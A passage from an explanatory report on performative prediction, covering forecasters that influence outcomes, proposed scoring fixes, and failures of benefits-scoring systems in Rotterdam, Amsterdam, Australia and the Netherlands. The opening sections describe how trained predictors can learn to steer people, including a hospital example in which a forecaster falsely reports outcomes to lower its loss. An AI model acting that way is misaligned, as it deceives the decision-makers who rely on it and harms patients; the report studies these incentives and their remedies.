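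The researchers tried to remedy this by repeatedly moving the models between separate copies of the environment, so that one model's steering would benefit whichever model came next. This worked well in the two small tests but not in the news simulation.

### Does a model trained on past data have a reason to steer?

These were very small systems in worlds designed to include an incentive to steer people. One objection is that most predictors wouldn't learn to steer because they learn from past data, which they can't change. This is right for a model that its developers train once on a fixed set of records and choose by its loss on other fixed records. Such a model may still change people once it is in use, but neither its training nor its selection rewarded it for doing so.

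Plain retraining does not reward steering either. A newspaper that kept updating its forecast to match the latest true chance would settle at the honest 50%, even though that forecast has the highest loss.

The result changes if someone chooses between versions by how they perform in use. Suppose a company makes ten versions of the bank forecaster, tries each in a different town and keeps the one with the lowest loss. A version that always predicts close to 0% or close to 100% will win. The company doesn't have to intend this, and the version needs no information about its influence. Digital companies regularly run such trials, known as A/B tests, and Hardt and colleagues list them among the ways a firm can optimise for the data its model will produce. Population-based training automates roughly this process of repeated retraining followed by selection.

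A system could also come to steer people without live trials. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) points out that a system able to plan could work out the expected score of each possible forecast, including its effect on people, and choose the best. It would then pick 0% or 100% the first time anyone used it. A system trained only on past data might also learn to report whatever gets the best score instead of what is true, because the two goals lead to the same answers on that data and differ only when the answers can affect events.

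The sceptic's argument therefore depends on the whole process that produced the system, including how people picked the final version. There is evidence from simulations that training can find an incentive to steer, and from real users that platforms can influence people. None of these studies shows a deployed system that lowered its loss by steering.

### Scoring forecasts that nobody reads

One proposed fix is to score a forecast only when it has had no chance to influence anybody. Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, applied this to an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. Rarely and at random, the system hides an answer from everyone, and an automatic process waits for the outcome and scores the hidden answer. Answers that people read receive no score. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that this removes the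 incentive for self-fulfilling forecasts, because what happens when people read an answer has no effect on the reward.

The answers then accurately describe what would happen if nobody read them. Suppose the chance of a bank run is 30% when the newspaper publishes nothing. The oracle will forecast 30%, and publishing that forecast will raise the chance to 38%.

Armstrong and O'Rorke used 26 invented companies to illustrate how an oracle's accuracy can differ between hidden and published forecasts. The companies' profits rose when investors read a forecast, so a company heading for a profit of 6 would make 7.8 if investors saw a forecast of 6. The oracle's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but stayed high on published ones.

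This is a good design for warnings. Someone who asks about a coming risk wants to know what will happen if nobody acts, and *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that such a forecast should ideally lead people to prevent what it predicts. The design is less useful to someone who needs to know what will happen once the forecast is published.

Scoring an oracle only on hidden answers also restricts the questions that people can ask. To find out whether a medical treatment will work, doctors must try the treatment when the answer is hidden, because otherwise there is no outcome to score. They also can't put the same question to a second oracle when the first one's answer is hidden, because the first oracle's best answer would then take account of people reading the second one's.

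Hidden answers are also the only source of training data. If the system hides one answer in a hundred, it needs about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored cases. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes hiding answers only inside the system's model of the world. This avoids withholding real answers, but the forecasts then depend on the model being accurate about a situation that never occurs.

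### Changing the scoring rule

Another approach is to publish every forecast and look for a scoring rule that still rewards honesty. For events with two possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues showed that such a rule exists if there is a known limit on how strongly people react. The rule can bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to the truth, but the rewards become absurdly uneven. In their example, an expert might get millions of dollars for being accurate when the chance is near two thirds and a few cents when it is near one half. They proved that every rule that works has this defect. With three or more outcomes, no rule can guarantee forecasts that are arbitrarily close to honest.

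*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs simple rules that discourage manipulation of events with two outcomes, in a model that also includes audits.

A third possibility is to score only a forecast's inaccuracy and ignore how uncertain the event is. In the bank table, this means using only the column for wrong forecasts, which is zero for the honest forecast and positive for the others. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) proved in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that scores based on an unbiased estimate of this inaccuracy lead to correct forecasts, where a correct forecast exists.

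A single outcome can't provide an unbiased estimate of the gap (p − q)², where p is the forecast and q is the true chance. Two independent outcomes with the same chance can, because the product of the forecast's errors on them averages (p − q)². A lender with many similar applicants could use this method, but a newspaper writing about one bank could not.

Oesterheld and colleagues also suggest keeping the rule unchanged and relying on repeated retraining, which leads to honest forecasts when it settles. But more than one forecast may be honest. In their own example of a bank run, where readers react differently, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all come true. Retraining would settle at 10% if it started at 50%, and at 90% if it started at 70%. Both results are honest, but depositors would much prefer the first.

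### Putting forecasters in competition

A forecaster can also give a separate prediction for each action people might take, as the school could do for pupils with and without a tutor. Boeken and colleagues showed that these predictions can all be correct if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action. But the forecaster may still influence which action people choose, and can gain by misleading them.

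In Hudson's hospital example, patients of a certain type have a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. If a forecaster reports both numbers honestly, the hospital provides the care, and the forecaster's expected squared error is 0.16. If the forecaster instead claims that the chance of death is 95% with extra care, the hospital withholds it. The forecaster is then scored only on its correct 90% forecast, and its expected squared error falls to 0.09. The false claim doesn't affect the score because nobody finds out what would have happened with the care.

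Hudson's solution is to use two or more forecasters and score each one by how much better it does than the others. Making an event easier to predict then gives no forecaster an advantage, because it improves every forecaster's score equally. If both forecasters claim 95%, either could switch to the honest 20%. The hospital acts on the more optimistic forecast for each option, so it would then provide the care. The honest forecaster's expected loss would be 0.16 and the other's 0.7225, so the honest one would score much better.

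Hudson proved that when all the forecasters know the true probabilities, honest reporting is an equilibrium, and in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the action with the best true prospects. Among scoring rules that treat all actions and outcomes alike, only this zero-sum kind can achieve both results. The guarantee of honesty is weaker for actions the decision-maker doesn't take, but the decision-maker can strengthen it by sometimes choosing at random among acceptable actions.

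Hudson tested the idea in a simulation with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes. A simulated user chose an action using a model's predictions, and the training deliberately accounted for their effect on that choice. With ordinary scoring, the model became more accurate about the actions the user chose but less accurate about all the actions taken together, and the user's results soon stopped improving. With competitive scoring, accuracy rose on both measures and the user's results kept improving.

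A second experiment began with models that had already learned to steer. Competition between two slightly different predictions from the same model reduced steering faster and by more than training that only removed the incentive to steer.

The proofs assume that all the forecasters have the same information, but separate companies or experts rarely do. In the simulation, the two predictions came from one model, and competition still worked when they differed slightly. Hudson has not yet tested the method on real data.

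How finely people divide up the actions also matters. If a diner asks only which restaurant to visit, a forecaster can still influence what the diner orders, for example by predicting disappointment so that the diner chooses something cheap. Hudson shows that a decision-maker can search a long list of detailed actions efficiently, but somebody has to write a list that includes every choice the forecast might affect.

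## What went wrong in benefits-scoring systems?

A benefits-scoring system is a rule or model that scores claimants of public benefits for need, eligibility, error or fraud. A benefits office finds out whether a claim contains an error only when somebody checks it. Many of these systems are trained on the results of earlier checks, so they depend on selective labels, which are outcomes recorded only for the people whom earlier decisions picked out.

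Several benefits-scoring systems have failed in public. In most cases the documents show a simpler cause than feedback, such as a wrong rule or a model that predicted poorly.

### A record that feeds itself

In this version of the benefits office example, 10% of claims in both the northern and southern districts contain errors. Past checks happen to have found 12 errors in the north and 8 in the south. The office can make 100 checks a month and makes them all in the district with more recorded errors. Each month, investigators check 100 northern claims, find 10 errors and add them to the record, so the north continues to have more recorded errors. After ten months, the record shows 112 errors in the north and 8 in the south. The north appears to have 14 times as many errors, although the two error rates are the same.

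Sending every check to the leader is an extreme policy, but a milder one has the same flaw. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a police force that visits two areas in proportion to the crimes it has found in each. The paper represents the record of crimes as an urn of balls in two colours, one for each area. Each day the force draws a ball, visits the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, the force adds another ball of that colour.

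If the two crime rates are equal, each area's share of the visits settles at a random level that depends on the starting record. For a benefits office that starts with 12 for the north and 8 for the other area and picks each check in this way, the north's final share would average 60% and could easily be anywhere between 50% and 70%. There is an 82% chance that it would settle above half. Further checks don't bring the office closer to the correct share of 50%.

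A small real difference between the areas makes the problem worse. If the officer finds crime on 10% of visits to one area and 11% of visits to the other, the force ends up visiting only the second. Ensign and colleagues also ran the model with estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. Of the two areas with the most recorded incidents, one should have received 56.7% of the visits, but the model eventually sent it all of them.

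Crime reports from residents reduce the distortion because they also come from areas that the police don't visit. By the model's formula, if these reports had half the weight in the Oakland data, the first area's share would be about 60%. Ensign and colleagues found similar problems when they simulated PredPol, a commercial policing program. Their proofs and simulations show how a loop can arise but don't measure how often one has occurred.

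### How random checks help

Random checks break the loop because earlier findings no longer determine where investigators look. Suppose the office reserves 20 of its 100 monthly checks for claims drawn at random, ten from each district. After ten months, it will have made 100 random checks in each district and can expect to find about 10 errors in each. That is enough to show that the south has errors, but 100 checks per district are far too few to distinguish an error rate of 10% from one of 11%.

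The office has to analyse the random checks separately. If it adds them to the old record and keeps sending the other 80 checks north, the totals will be about 102 to 18, and the north will still look much worse. Dividing errors by checks would give the right answer here, but only because the checked claims in each district are typical of the rest. If investigators had chosen the northern claims because of tips, that rate would also be misleading.

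Another remedy, proposed by Ensign and colleagues, is to discard some findings from the places that are checked most. Suppose the office finds 9 errors in 90 checks in the north and 1 error in 10 checks in the south. It keeps each northern finding with a probability of 10% and each southern finding with a probability of 90%. On average, it adds 0.9 errors to the record for each district, which correctly reflects their equal error rates.

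Both remedies depend on investigators being equally good at finding errors wherever they look. If they search northern files more thoroughly, or judge unclear payslips there more harshly, random checks will reproduce that bias.

### Rotterdam

During the 2017–2018 session of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, one speaker in a debate described almost the same problem, but with neighbourhoods instead of districts. By then Rotterdam had built a model from its past investigations.

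The city used the model from 2017 to 2021 to score about 30,000 people on social assistance for the risk that they were receiving more than they were entitled to. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model, its code and, through a mistake by the city, its training data. The model had 315 inputs, including age, languages spoken and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. A high score could trigger a new investigation, and the city referred about 1,000 people a year in this way. Some had to hand over bank statements, while investigators searched other people's homes and counted their toothbrushes.

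Gemeente Rotterdam's draft project report, *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (2018), defines a past case as positive if the investigation led the city to reclaim money, or to adjust or end the benefit. This label did not separate fraud from honest mistakes, because the records were often not enough to establish intent. According to a ministerial answer published by the Tweede Kamer (2021), the city argued in its defence that the model estimated risk and did not detect fraud.

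The project team used investigations of about 33,000 people between 2007 and 2015 for the early versions. Nearly all had begun with a signal, such as a tip from a resident or a record of wages. About half the cases were positive, compared with 10% to 25% in random samples of everyone on social assistance. The team knew the sample was unrepresentative and warned that the model's apparent success on it would not carry over.

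Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it chose people for interviews by random sampling, by themed studies of particular questions, and by the model's scores, and that all three fed into later training data. It also retrained the model every year. A feedback loop was therefore possible, because the model helped choose the cases used to train later versions.

Selection left some groups almost absent from the training data. People under 27 made up about 7% of those on social assistance, but the training set included only 52 of them, whereas a representative set of the same size would have had about 880. Age was still the model's most important input, and young people received higher scores.

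Investigators had also changed some of the records the project team used. In the first data set, people whose recorded home was Breda or Suriname were much more likely to have an unlawful benefit. But anyone known to live outside Rotterdam could not have got the benefit. Investigators had probably discovered the real address and entered it afterwards, so the model was predicting the result of an investigation from information that the investigation had produced. The team fixed this with a script, called Tardis, that reconstructed what the city knew just before each investigation.

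### Did Rotterdam's model create a loop?

In 2017 the city tested the model on 151 of the highest-scoring people and 101 people chosen at random. The investigators did not know who was in which group.

| Result of the investigation | High scores | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| City ended the benefit or reclaimed money | 40.4% | 30.7% |
| City ended the benefit | 22.5% | 8.9% |

The difference in the first row could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13), but the one in the second is much harder to explain that way (p < 0.01). The model seems to have had some predictive value, but about 60% of the high scorers went through an investigation that neither ended their benefit nor led to a repayment.

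The label, which recorded whether investigators found a problem, was unstable. Investigators in Rotterdam found problems in 24% of randomly sampled cases in 2015, 31% in the pilot, and 16% of the first thousand cases in a later study in one part of the city. Differences between the people sampled may explain part of this variation, but Gemeente Rotterdam also suggests that investigators may have changed how they made decisions. A model trained on such labels partly learns how investigators make decisions.

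Everyone in the high-scoring group had appeared in the city's fraud records before, even if only because of a single report, compared with 31% of the random group. The number of earlier investigations was one of the nine most influential inputs, and most of the others concerned the person's dealings with the city, such as recent appointments. The project team asked whether these people were more likely to break the rules or only more likely to be caught. It warned that the model could keep selecting the same people in a self-reinforcing loop.

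This was a warning about the future, not a finding. To show that a loop had developed, researchers would have to compare successive versions of the model and find that each concentrated more on people earlier versions had picked, without a matching difference in random samples. Rotterdam had some random samples, which would have weakened any loop. The documented failures are selective labels and limited accuracy.

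Lighthouse Reports also found that people with poor Dutch were more than twice as likely as proficient speakers to be flagged. It could not check whether the model was more often wrong about them, because the city withheld the outcomes of the investigations. The finding shows unequal treatment, but not that earlier scores caused it.

In *gekleurde technologie* (2021), Rotterdam's Court of Audit (Rekenkamer Rotterdam) criticised the city for not evaluating whether its algorithms did better than older methods, and warned that using low literacy as an input could produce biased results. The city suspended its benefits-scoring model that year. An independent commission later considered what a responsible version would need. It advised combining algorithmic profiles with random samples and expert-designed profiles, so that errors in one method would not keep reinforcing themselves (El Aazani,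 Dechesne and colleagues, *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, 2023). The commission was also willing to allow more inputs if a high score led to an offer of help instead of an accusation.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid what had happened in Rotterdam. Its system, Smart Check, scored new applications for social assistance, not people already receiving it. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator. According to the national Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, one employee then confirmed that the case needed investigating, a second investigated it and a third made the decision. The city wanted to investigate fewer applications and find problems in a larger share of those it investigated.

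Amsterdam's model used 15 inputs, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out age, sex and nationality. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city trained it on 3,400 past investigations. Each was labelled by whether the case had been worth investigating, which the city admitted was open to interpretation. A separate analysis by Lighthouse Reports found that more than half the training cases were labelled worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

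In the pre-pilot, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city measured fairness by the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, which was 17.7% for non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% for Dutch ones. The model therefore treated non-Dutch applicants worse on this measure. But among the people it flagged, it was wrong about 39.6% of the Dutch and 33.3% of the non-Dutch, so it treated the Dutch worse by that measure. Both results were possible because the model flagged far more non-Dutch applicants overall.

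The city reweighted the training data to correct the bias it had chosen to measure. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to the others. It did the opposite among the remaining cases. The difference between nationalities almost disappeared, and internal tests suggested the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city then tried the model on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023. This pilot ran from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, but from April to July according to the Algorithm Register.

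| Who made the choice | More often wrongly flagged, by nationality | More often wrongly flagged, by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, pre-pilot | Non-Dutch, by about 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, before launch | Almost no difference | Men, about as before |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

In the live pilot, the bias reversed. Investigations rose instead of falling, and the model was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. The city ended the experiment in November 2023, after spending about €500,000 on it, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte.

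### Why did Smart Check get worse?

Investigations probably increased because a model trained on data in which half the cases are positive gives scores that are much too high where positive cases are rare. In such training data, a score of 0.56 means odds of about 1.27 to 1. If only 7% of real applications need investigating, multiplying those odds by 7/93 corrects them to about 0.096 to 1, or a 9% chance. The city would have needed a cutoff of about 0.93 to select applications that were more likely than not to need investigating. These figures are only a guide, because the 7% is the share that caseworkers flagged, not a measured error rate.

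Lighthouse Reports agrees that the cutoff was probably too low and that raising it would have been easy, but does not think this fully explains the reversed bias. It also says the decline in performance is hard to attribute. The applicants in 2023 may have differed from earlier ones, or the reweighting may have worked only on the data the city designed it for.

The difference could also be due to chance. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were men and half were women, and that the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women. The women's rate would be 22% higher, but the difference would be only 1.8 times its standard error, too small to rule out chance. The actual numbers may be stronger or weaker evidence than these.

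Smart Check's documented failures are an unrepresentative training set, poor accuracy in use and bias that changed direction. Nobody has established that performative effects caused them. There is no evidence that applicants changed their behaviour in response to Smart Check, and the city did not repeatedly retrain it on its own decisions.

The pilot also makes a fair comparison difficult. The Pulitzer Center says that a human reviewed the same applications as the model, but Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced the old process, leaving the city with nothing to compare it to. If nobody independently reviewed the applications that the model passed, the city could not know how many errors the model had missed.

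Some objections did not depend on the pilot's results. In March 2022, the Participation Council, which includes people on benefits, had called for the project to end. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. But Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, points out that ending the pilot meant returning to caseworkers whose decisions Amsterdam's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals.

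### Robodebt and unanswered letters

A system can produce false evidence without making predictions. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, had no trained model and no labels. It compared people's benefit records with their income tax records and calculated debts with an incorrect rule.

Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax records gave earnings over a longer period, often a whole year. If the two records did not seem to match, the government asked the person to explain. If the person did not reply, or could not supply details that might be several years old, the scheme spread the earnings evenly over the period and treated the average as the person's actual fortnightly earnings.

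Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half. The student's income for the year is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The rule therefore attributes A$13,000 of earnings to the half-year on benefits, when the student earned nothing. It would produce this error even if nobody knew about the scheme or changed anything because of it.

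In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on such averaging was not valid. When the court approved a settlement in 2021, the judge said the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded in its 2023 report that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

Treating silence as agreement can also corrupt the record of who owes money. Suppose an office sends letters to 1,000 people, of whom 200 owe money, and 30% of both groups do not reply. The office correctly assesses everyone who replies and finds 140 real debts. It then records a debt for all 300 people who did not reply, although 240 of them owe nothing, so more than half of the 440 recorded debts are false. A model trained on this record would partly learn to recognise people who don't answer letters, and its scores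 would repeat the office's mistake. Robodebt had no such model.

A similar failure occurred in Michigan, where an automated system could treat an unanswered questionnaire as grounds for a finding of fraud. According to the Pulitzer Center, the state falsely accused 40,000 people of unemployment fraud.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance and checked afterwards whether parents had been entitled to it. Parents had to pay part of the childcare costs themselves. A parliamentary committee's 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), described an all-or-nothing approach, in which a family could lose the whole benefit over a small shortfall or a missing document. For example, a parent who had received €10,000 but could not prove they had paid the last €500 of their own share might have to repay all €10,000.

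The authority could then treat a large debt as evidence of intent or gross negligence, a finding that barred the family from an ordinary payment plan. Yet the debt was often large only because of the all-or-nothing approach. Officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected a childminding agency, without first establishing that each parent had done something wrong.

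The Dutch tax authority used a model to score applications for the risk of error. The model learned from past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect, and officials manually checked new applications with high scores. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the model's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. But the group investigations began with suspicions about agencies, not with individual scores, and Lighthouse Reports says the extent of the model's role in the scandal remains unclear.

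The Pulitzer Center reports that the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years. Most were migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

If the model was trained on decisions made under the all-or-nothing approach, a missing receipt could have caused an application to be labelled incorrect, and similar families could have received higher scores later. This loop is plausible, but the committee's findings do not depend on it. Most of the harm came from how officials interpreted the law and treated missing evidence, and a more accurate model would not have prevented that harm.

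### Did people stop claiming?

People who are entitled to benefits may stop claiming them if they fear an investigation or a debt. The scoring system would then have changed both their behaviour and the data, because the remaining claimants would no longer be typical of people in need. There is little evidence that this happened in these cases, because the official inquiries looked mainly at people the authorities had pursued, and people who never apply do not appear in claims records.

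To prove that a scoring system deters entitled people from claiming benefits, researchers would need to find people who were entitled to a benefit but did not claim it, and then compare similar people who were more and less exposed to the system. A fall in claims would not be enough, because claims also fall when more people find work or when the rules become stricter.

In Rotterdam's pilot, 8% of the high-scoring group left social assistance for work or study between the date of the data and the start of the investigations, compared with 3% of the random group. These people had not yet been investigated and did not know their scores, so the model had not frightened them into leaving, though an official could easily mistake the difference for deterrence.

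The project team suggested another explanation, which is that frequent contact with the city may mean either that someone is about to lose a benefit because of a problem or that they are about to find a job. The model had learned only from the first group and gave both groups high scores. The city therefore risked investigating people who were about to leave social assistance anyway.

The clearest evidence that a benefits score changed people's behaviour still comes from Colombia, where officials probably did much of the manipulation. In the Dutch and Australian cases, the documented failures were already present when the systems selected or accused people, and did not depend on how those people responded. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam informally, has asked why cities don't instead build a system to find people who are entitled to social assistance but have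 not applied.

### Systems still in use

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses machine learning to score requests for Universal Credit advances, loans to people waiting for their first payment. The model learned from past cases of fraud and error, and a high score sends a request to a caseworker for further checks. In a fairness analysis dated February 2024, the department found statistically significant differences in results by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the analysis, and The Guardian reported on it that December.

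The department said that a caseworker always makes the decision and that the findings raised no immediate concern about discrimination. It considered the system a reasonable and proportionate way to protect public money. The Public Law Project replied that the department was introducing tools before it understood whom they might harm. The analysis had not tested for bias by race, sex or religion.

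Human review can prevent a wrong score from becoming a wrong decision, but the department would need to check low-scoring requests at random to find out how often they contain errors. The published differences between groups may indicate bias, but they are not evidence of a feedback loop.

Another of the department's systems flagged housing benefit claims as high-risk. The Guardian reported in June 2024 that about two thirds of the claims flagged over three years were correct, and that some 200,000 people had faced an unnecessary check. The system may still have been better than choosing claims at random. If only 10% of all claims contained errors, a system that was right about a third of its flags would find errors more than three times as often as random checks would, but it would put two people with correct claims through a check for every error it found.

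Other agencies have published less. The French social security agency, CNAF, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its fraud model for bias. By June 2025 campaigners were taking the agency to court, claiming that the model discriminates against people with disabilities and people on low incomes.

Britain is also expanding checks that do not use a trained model. Under an Act passed in December 2025, the department can require banks to identify accounts that receive certain benefits and appear to break the rules, for example by holding more than the £16,000 savings limit for Universal Credit. Ministers have said a match will not count as proof of wrongdoing and a person will make any decision. Whether this avoids the failure behind Robodebt will depend partly on what the department does when a claimant doesn't answer a letter.

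## How can a score be tested once it changes outcomes?

Amsterdam's pilot of Smart Check may have left the city without a comparison group of applicants. Checking the model's forecasts against later outcomes would not have been a substitute, because a score can become more accurate by making people's outcomes worse.

### Better accuracy, more deaths

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical case of this kind. A hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of the side effects. It builds a model that uses a tumour's growth rate to predict whether the patient will live another six months, and it stops giving radiotherapy to patients with poor forecasts. People with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they get the poor forecasts. But fast-growing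 tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws the treatment from the patients who benefit most.

The following numbers are invented. There are 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast ones.

| | Hospital treats everyone | Hospital treats only slow tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow tumours | 80 | 80 |
| Survivors with fast tumours | 50 | 20 |
| Deaths | 70 | 100 |
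| AUC | 0.66 | 0.80 |

The AUC ("area under the curve") is a common measure of how well a model ranks people. For a model that predicts survival, it is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who survived got a more favourable forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting a tie as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

When the hospital treats everyone, the model ranks 44% of these pairs correctly because the survivor has a slow tumour and the other patient a fast one. Another 45% are ties because both patients have the same kind of tumour. Counting each tie as half gives 0.66. After the change, the model ranks 64% of pairs correctly and 32% are ties, which gives 0.80. The model looks better even though thirty more people die, because those deaths are among the patients it ranked lowest.

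A calibration check would reveal an error at first, because the model still forecasts a 50% chance of survival for fast tumours and only 20% of those patients now survive. The usual response is to retrain. The new model forecasts 80% for slow tumours and 20% for fast ones, and both figures are correct. If the hospital treats only patients with a forecast above 60%, it will keep refusing to treat patients with fast tumours. The model is now performatively stable, and its forecasts will pass every later calibration check.

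The opposite mistake is to withdraw a model that works. Suppose that 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have a heart attack without treatment. Doctors use a model to find the high-risk patients and give those patients a drug, which cuts the number of heart attacks in that group from 40 to 15. The model's AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.56 because the two groups' heart attack rates are now much closer.

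In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC rose even when the treatment had an ordinary-sized effect. They also proved that, in their simple setting, if a model is well calibrated both on the old data and after launch, then either doctors treat the same patients as before or the treatment makes no difference to those whose care changed. A loss of calibration at launch can therefore mean that a model is changing outcomes, for better or worse. They criticise American and European guidance on monitoring medical AI for concentrating on predictive performance.

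### What past data can show

Every patient in the hospital's old records had radiotherapy, so no number of those records could show how many people with fast-growing tumours would survive without it. Once the new policy begins, the hospital can see that survival has fallen, but a new drug, a different mix of patients or a bad winter could also change survival from one year to the next.

This is a case of outcome performativity, which means that the outcome depends on the prediction shown, even for people with the same features. To judge a new model before using it, an organisation needs to know

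M(x, ŷ) = the average outcome for people with features x if it shows them, or acts on, the prediction ŷ.

An organisation that knew M could put the new model's predictions into the formula and calculate the results. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) asked when an organisation can learn M from its records. They suggested saving every prediction, then training a second model with both the features and the saved predictions as inputs.

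Saving predictions is necessary but usually not enough, because most models always give the same prediction for the same features. Suppose a school forecasts a pupil's chance of graduating as 0.8x, where x is attendance from 0 to 1, and the true chance is 0.4x plus half the forecast. The true chance is then always 0.8x, so the school's records would look the same if it depended only on attendance or only on the forecast. If a new model lowered a pupil's forecast by 20 points, the true chance would fall by 10 points. It would fall by 0 if only attendance mattered, and by 20 if only the forecast did. No amount of data from the old model can distinguish these three cases.

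Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three situations in which the effect can be separated out:

- The predictions are partly random. Pupils with the same attendance then get different forecasts, and the school can compare them. It learns only about forecasts that such pupils had some chance of getting.
- The model is more complicated than the direct link between features and outcomes. If attendance affects graduation in a straight line but the forecast curves, any matching curve in the outcomes must come from the forecast.
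- The predictions are categories, such as "high risk" and "low risk". A sudden change in outcomes at the boundary must come from the label if everything else changes smoothly.

The second and third also require the prediction's effect to be separate from that of the features. This requirement would not hold if pupils with poor forecasts got a tutor, and the tutor helped frequent absentees more than other pupils. A comparison at the boundary would still be valid, but only for pupils close to it.

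Their tests used American census data with simulated effects. Including the predictions gave good results for new models when one of the conditions held, but made the results worse when none did. They advise using the method for small changes to a model already in use, because larger changes rely more on assumptions that can't be checked against the data.

### Assigning predictions at random

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, turn the random option into a test that an organisation can run before it has trained a model. It gives each case one of two predictions by the toss of a coin, waits for the outcomes and compares the two groups. If a and b are the chances of the outcome under the two predictions, the number of cases needed in each group is about

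N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²].

For chances of 50% and 60%, N is 190. For 50% and 51%, it is about 19,200. A real test needs more cases, because at these sizes it would miss a true effect about half the time. Detecting the effect four times out of five takes roughly twice as many cases.

Gower-Winter and Krempl knew of no data set collected to study outcome performativity, so they used records from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion website that had placed some recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of a page. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position had a detectable effect in the men's section (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87). The men's effect was so small that tests on random samples of 100,000 records detected it only 52% of the time. An item's position on a page is only loosely comparable to a forecast about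 a person, so the case is more useful as a warning that large samples can miss a small effect than as evidence of performativity.

The test also compares only averages. If a poor forecast motivates some pupils and discourages as many others, the two groups will have the same average results, and the school could wrongly conclude that its forecasts have no effect.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

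From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin scored its middle school pupils on their risk of not finishing high school on time. Its Dropout Early Warning System used more than 40 features and labelled each pupil as low, moderate or high risk. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) studied about 215,000 pupils to find out whether the scores were accurate and whether they helped.

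The scores ranked pupils well, with an AUC of 0.80. About 97% of pupils labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate group and under 70% of the high-risk group. Overall, the scores underestimated pupils' chances of graduating, and more so for white pupils. Among pupils whose actual chance of graduating was 80%, white pupils had scores of around 35% and others around 60%. A school that helped the lowest scorers first would therefore have put white pupils ahead of others at equal risk.

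Perdomo and colleagues estimated the effect of the labels by comparing nearly identical pupils on either side of a cutoff. Those just below it were labelled high risk, and those just above it moderate risk. Among the 1,888 pupils closest to the cutoff, the high-risk label raised the chance of graduating by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 11.6. A true effect of 4.8 points would be valuable, about the gap between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th, but the data are also consistent with no effect. The estimated effect of a moderate-risk label instead of a low-risk one was 2.2 points, again with an interval that includes zero.

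It is hard to say why the effect was not larger or clearer, because the state did not tell schools how to act on a score and, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), nobody systematically recorded what schools did. A label would have no effect if no teacher acted on it or if it led to useless tutoring.

Perdomo and colleagues also argue that the state did not need individual scores to decide where to send help. Choosing pupils by facts about their schools and districts would have worked just as well, since five schools accounted for a tenth of the state's dropouts.

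### A randomised trial in child protection

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial of a score that helped social workers in a large Colorado county decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted whether the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. Its AUC was 0.76, a little lower than Wisconsin's.

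The trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months from November 2020. A computer randomly chose half of the households, and the team of social workers could see the score only for those. Each household stayed in the same group if someone reported it again. The teams could ignore the score, but according to their notes, they looked at it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

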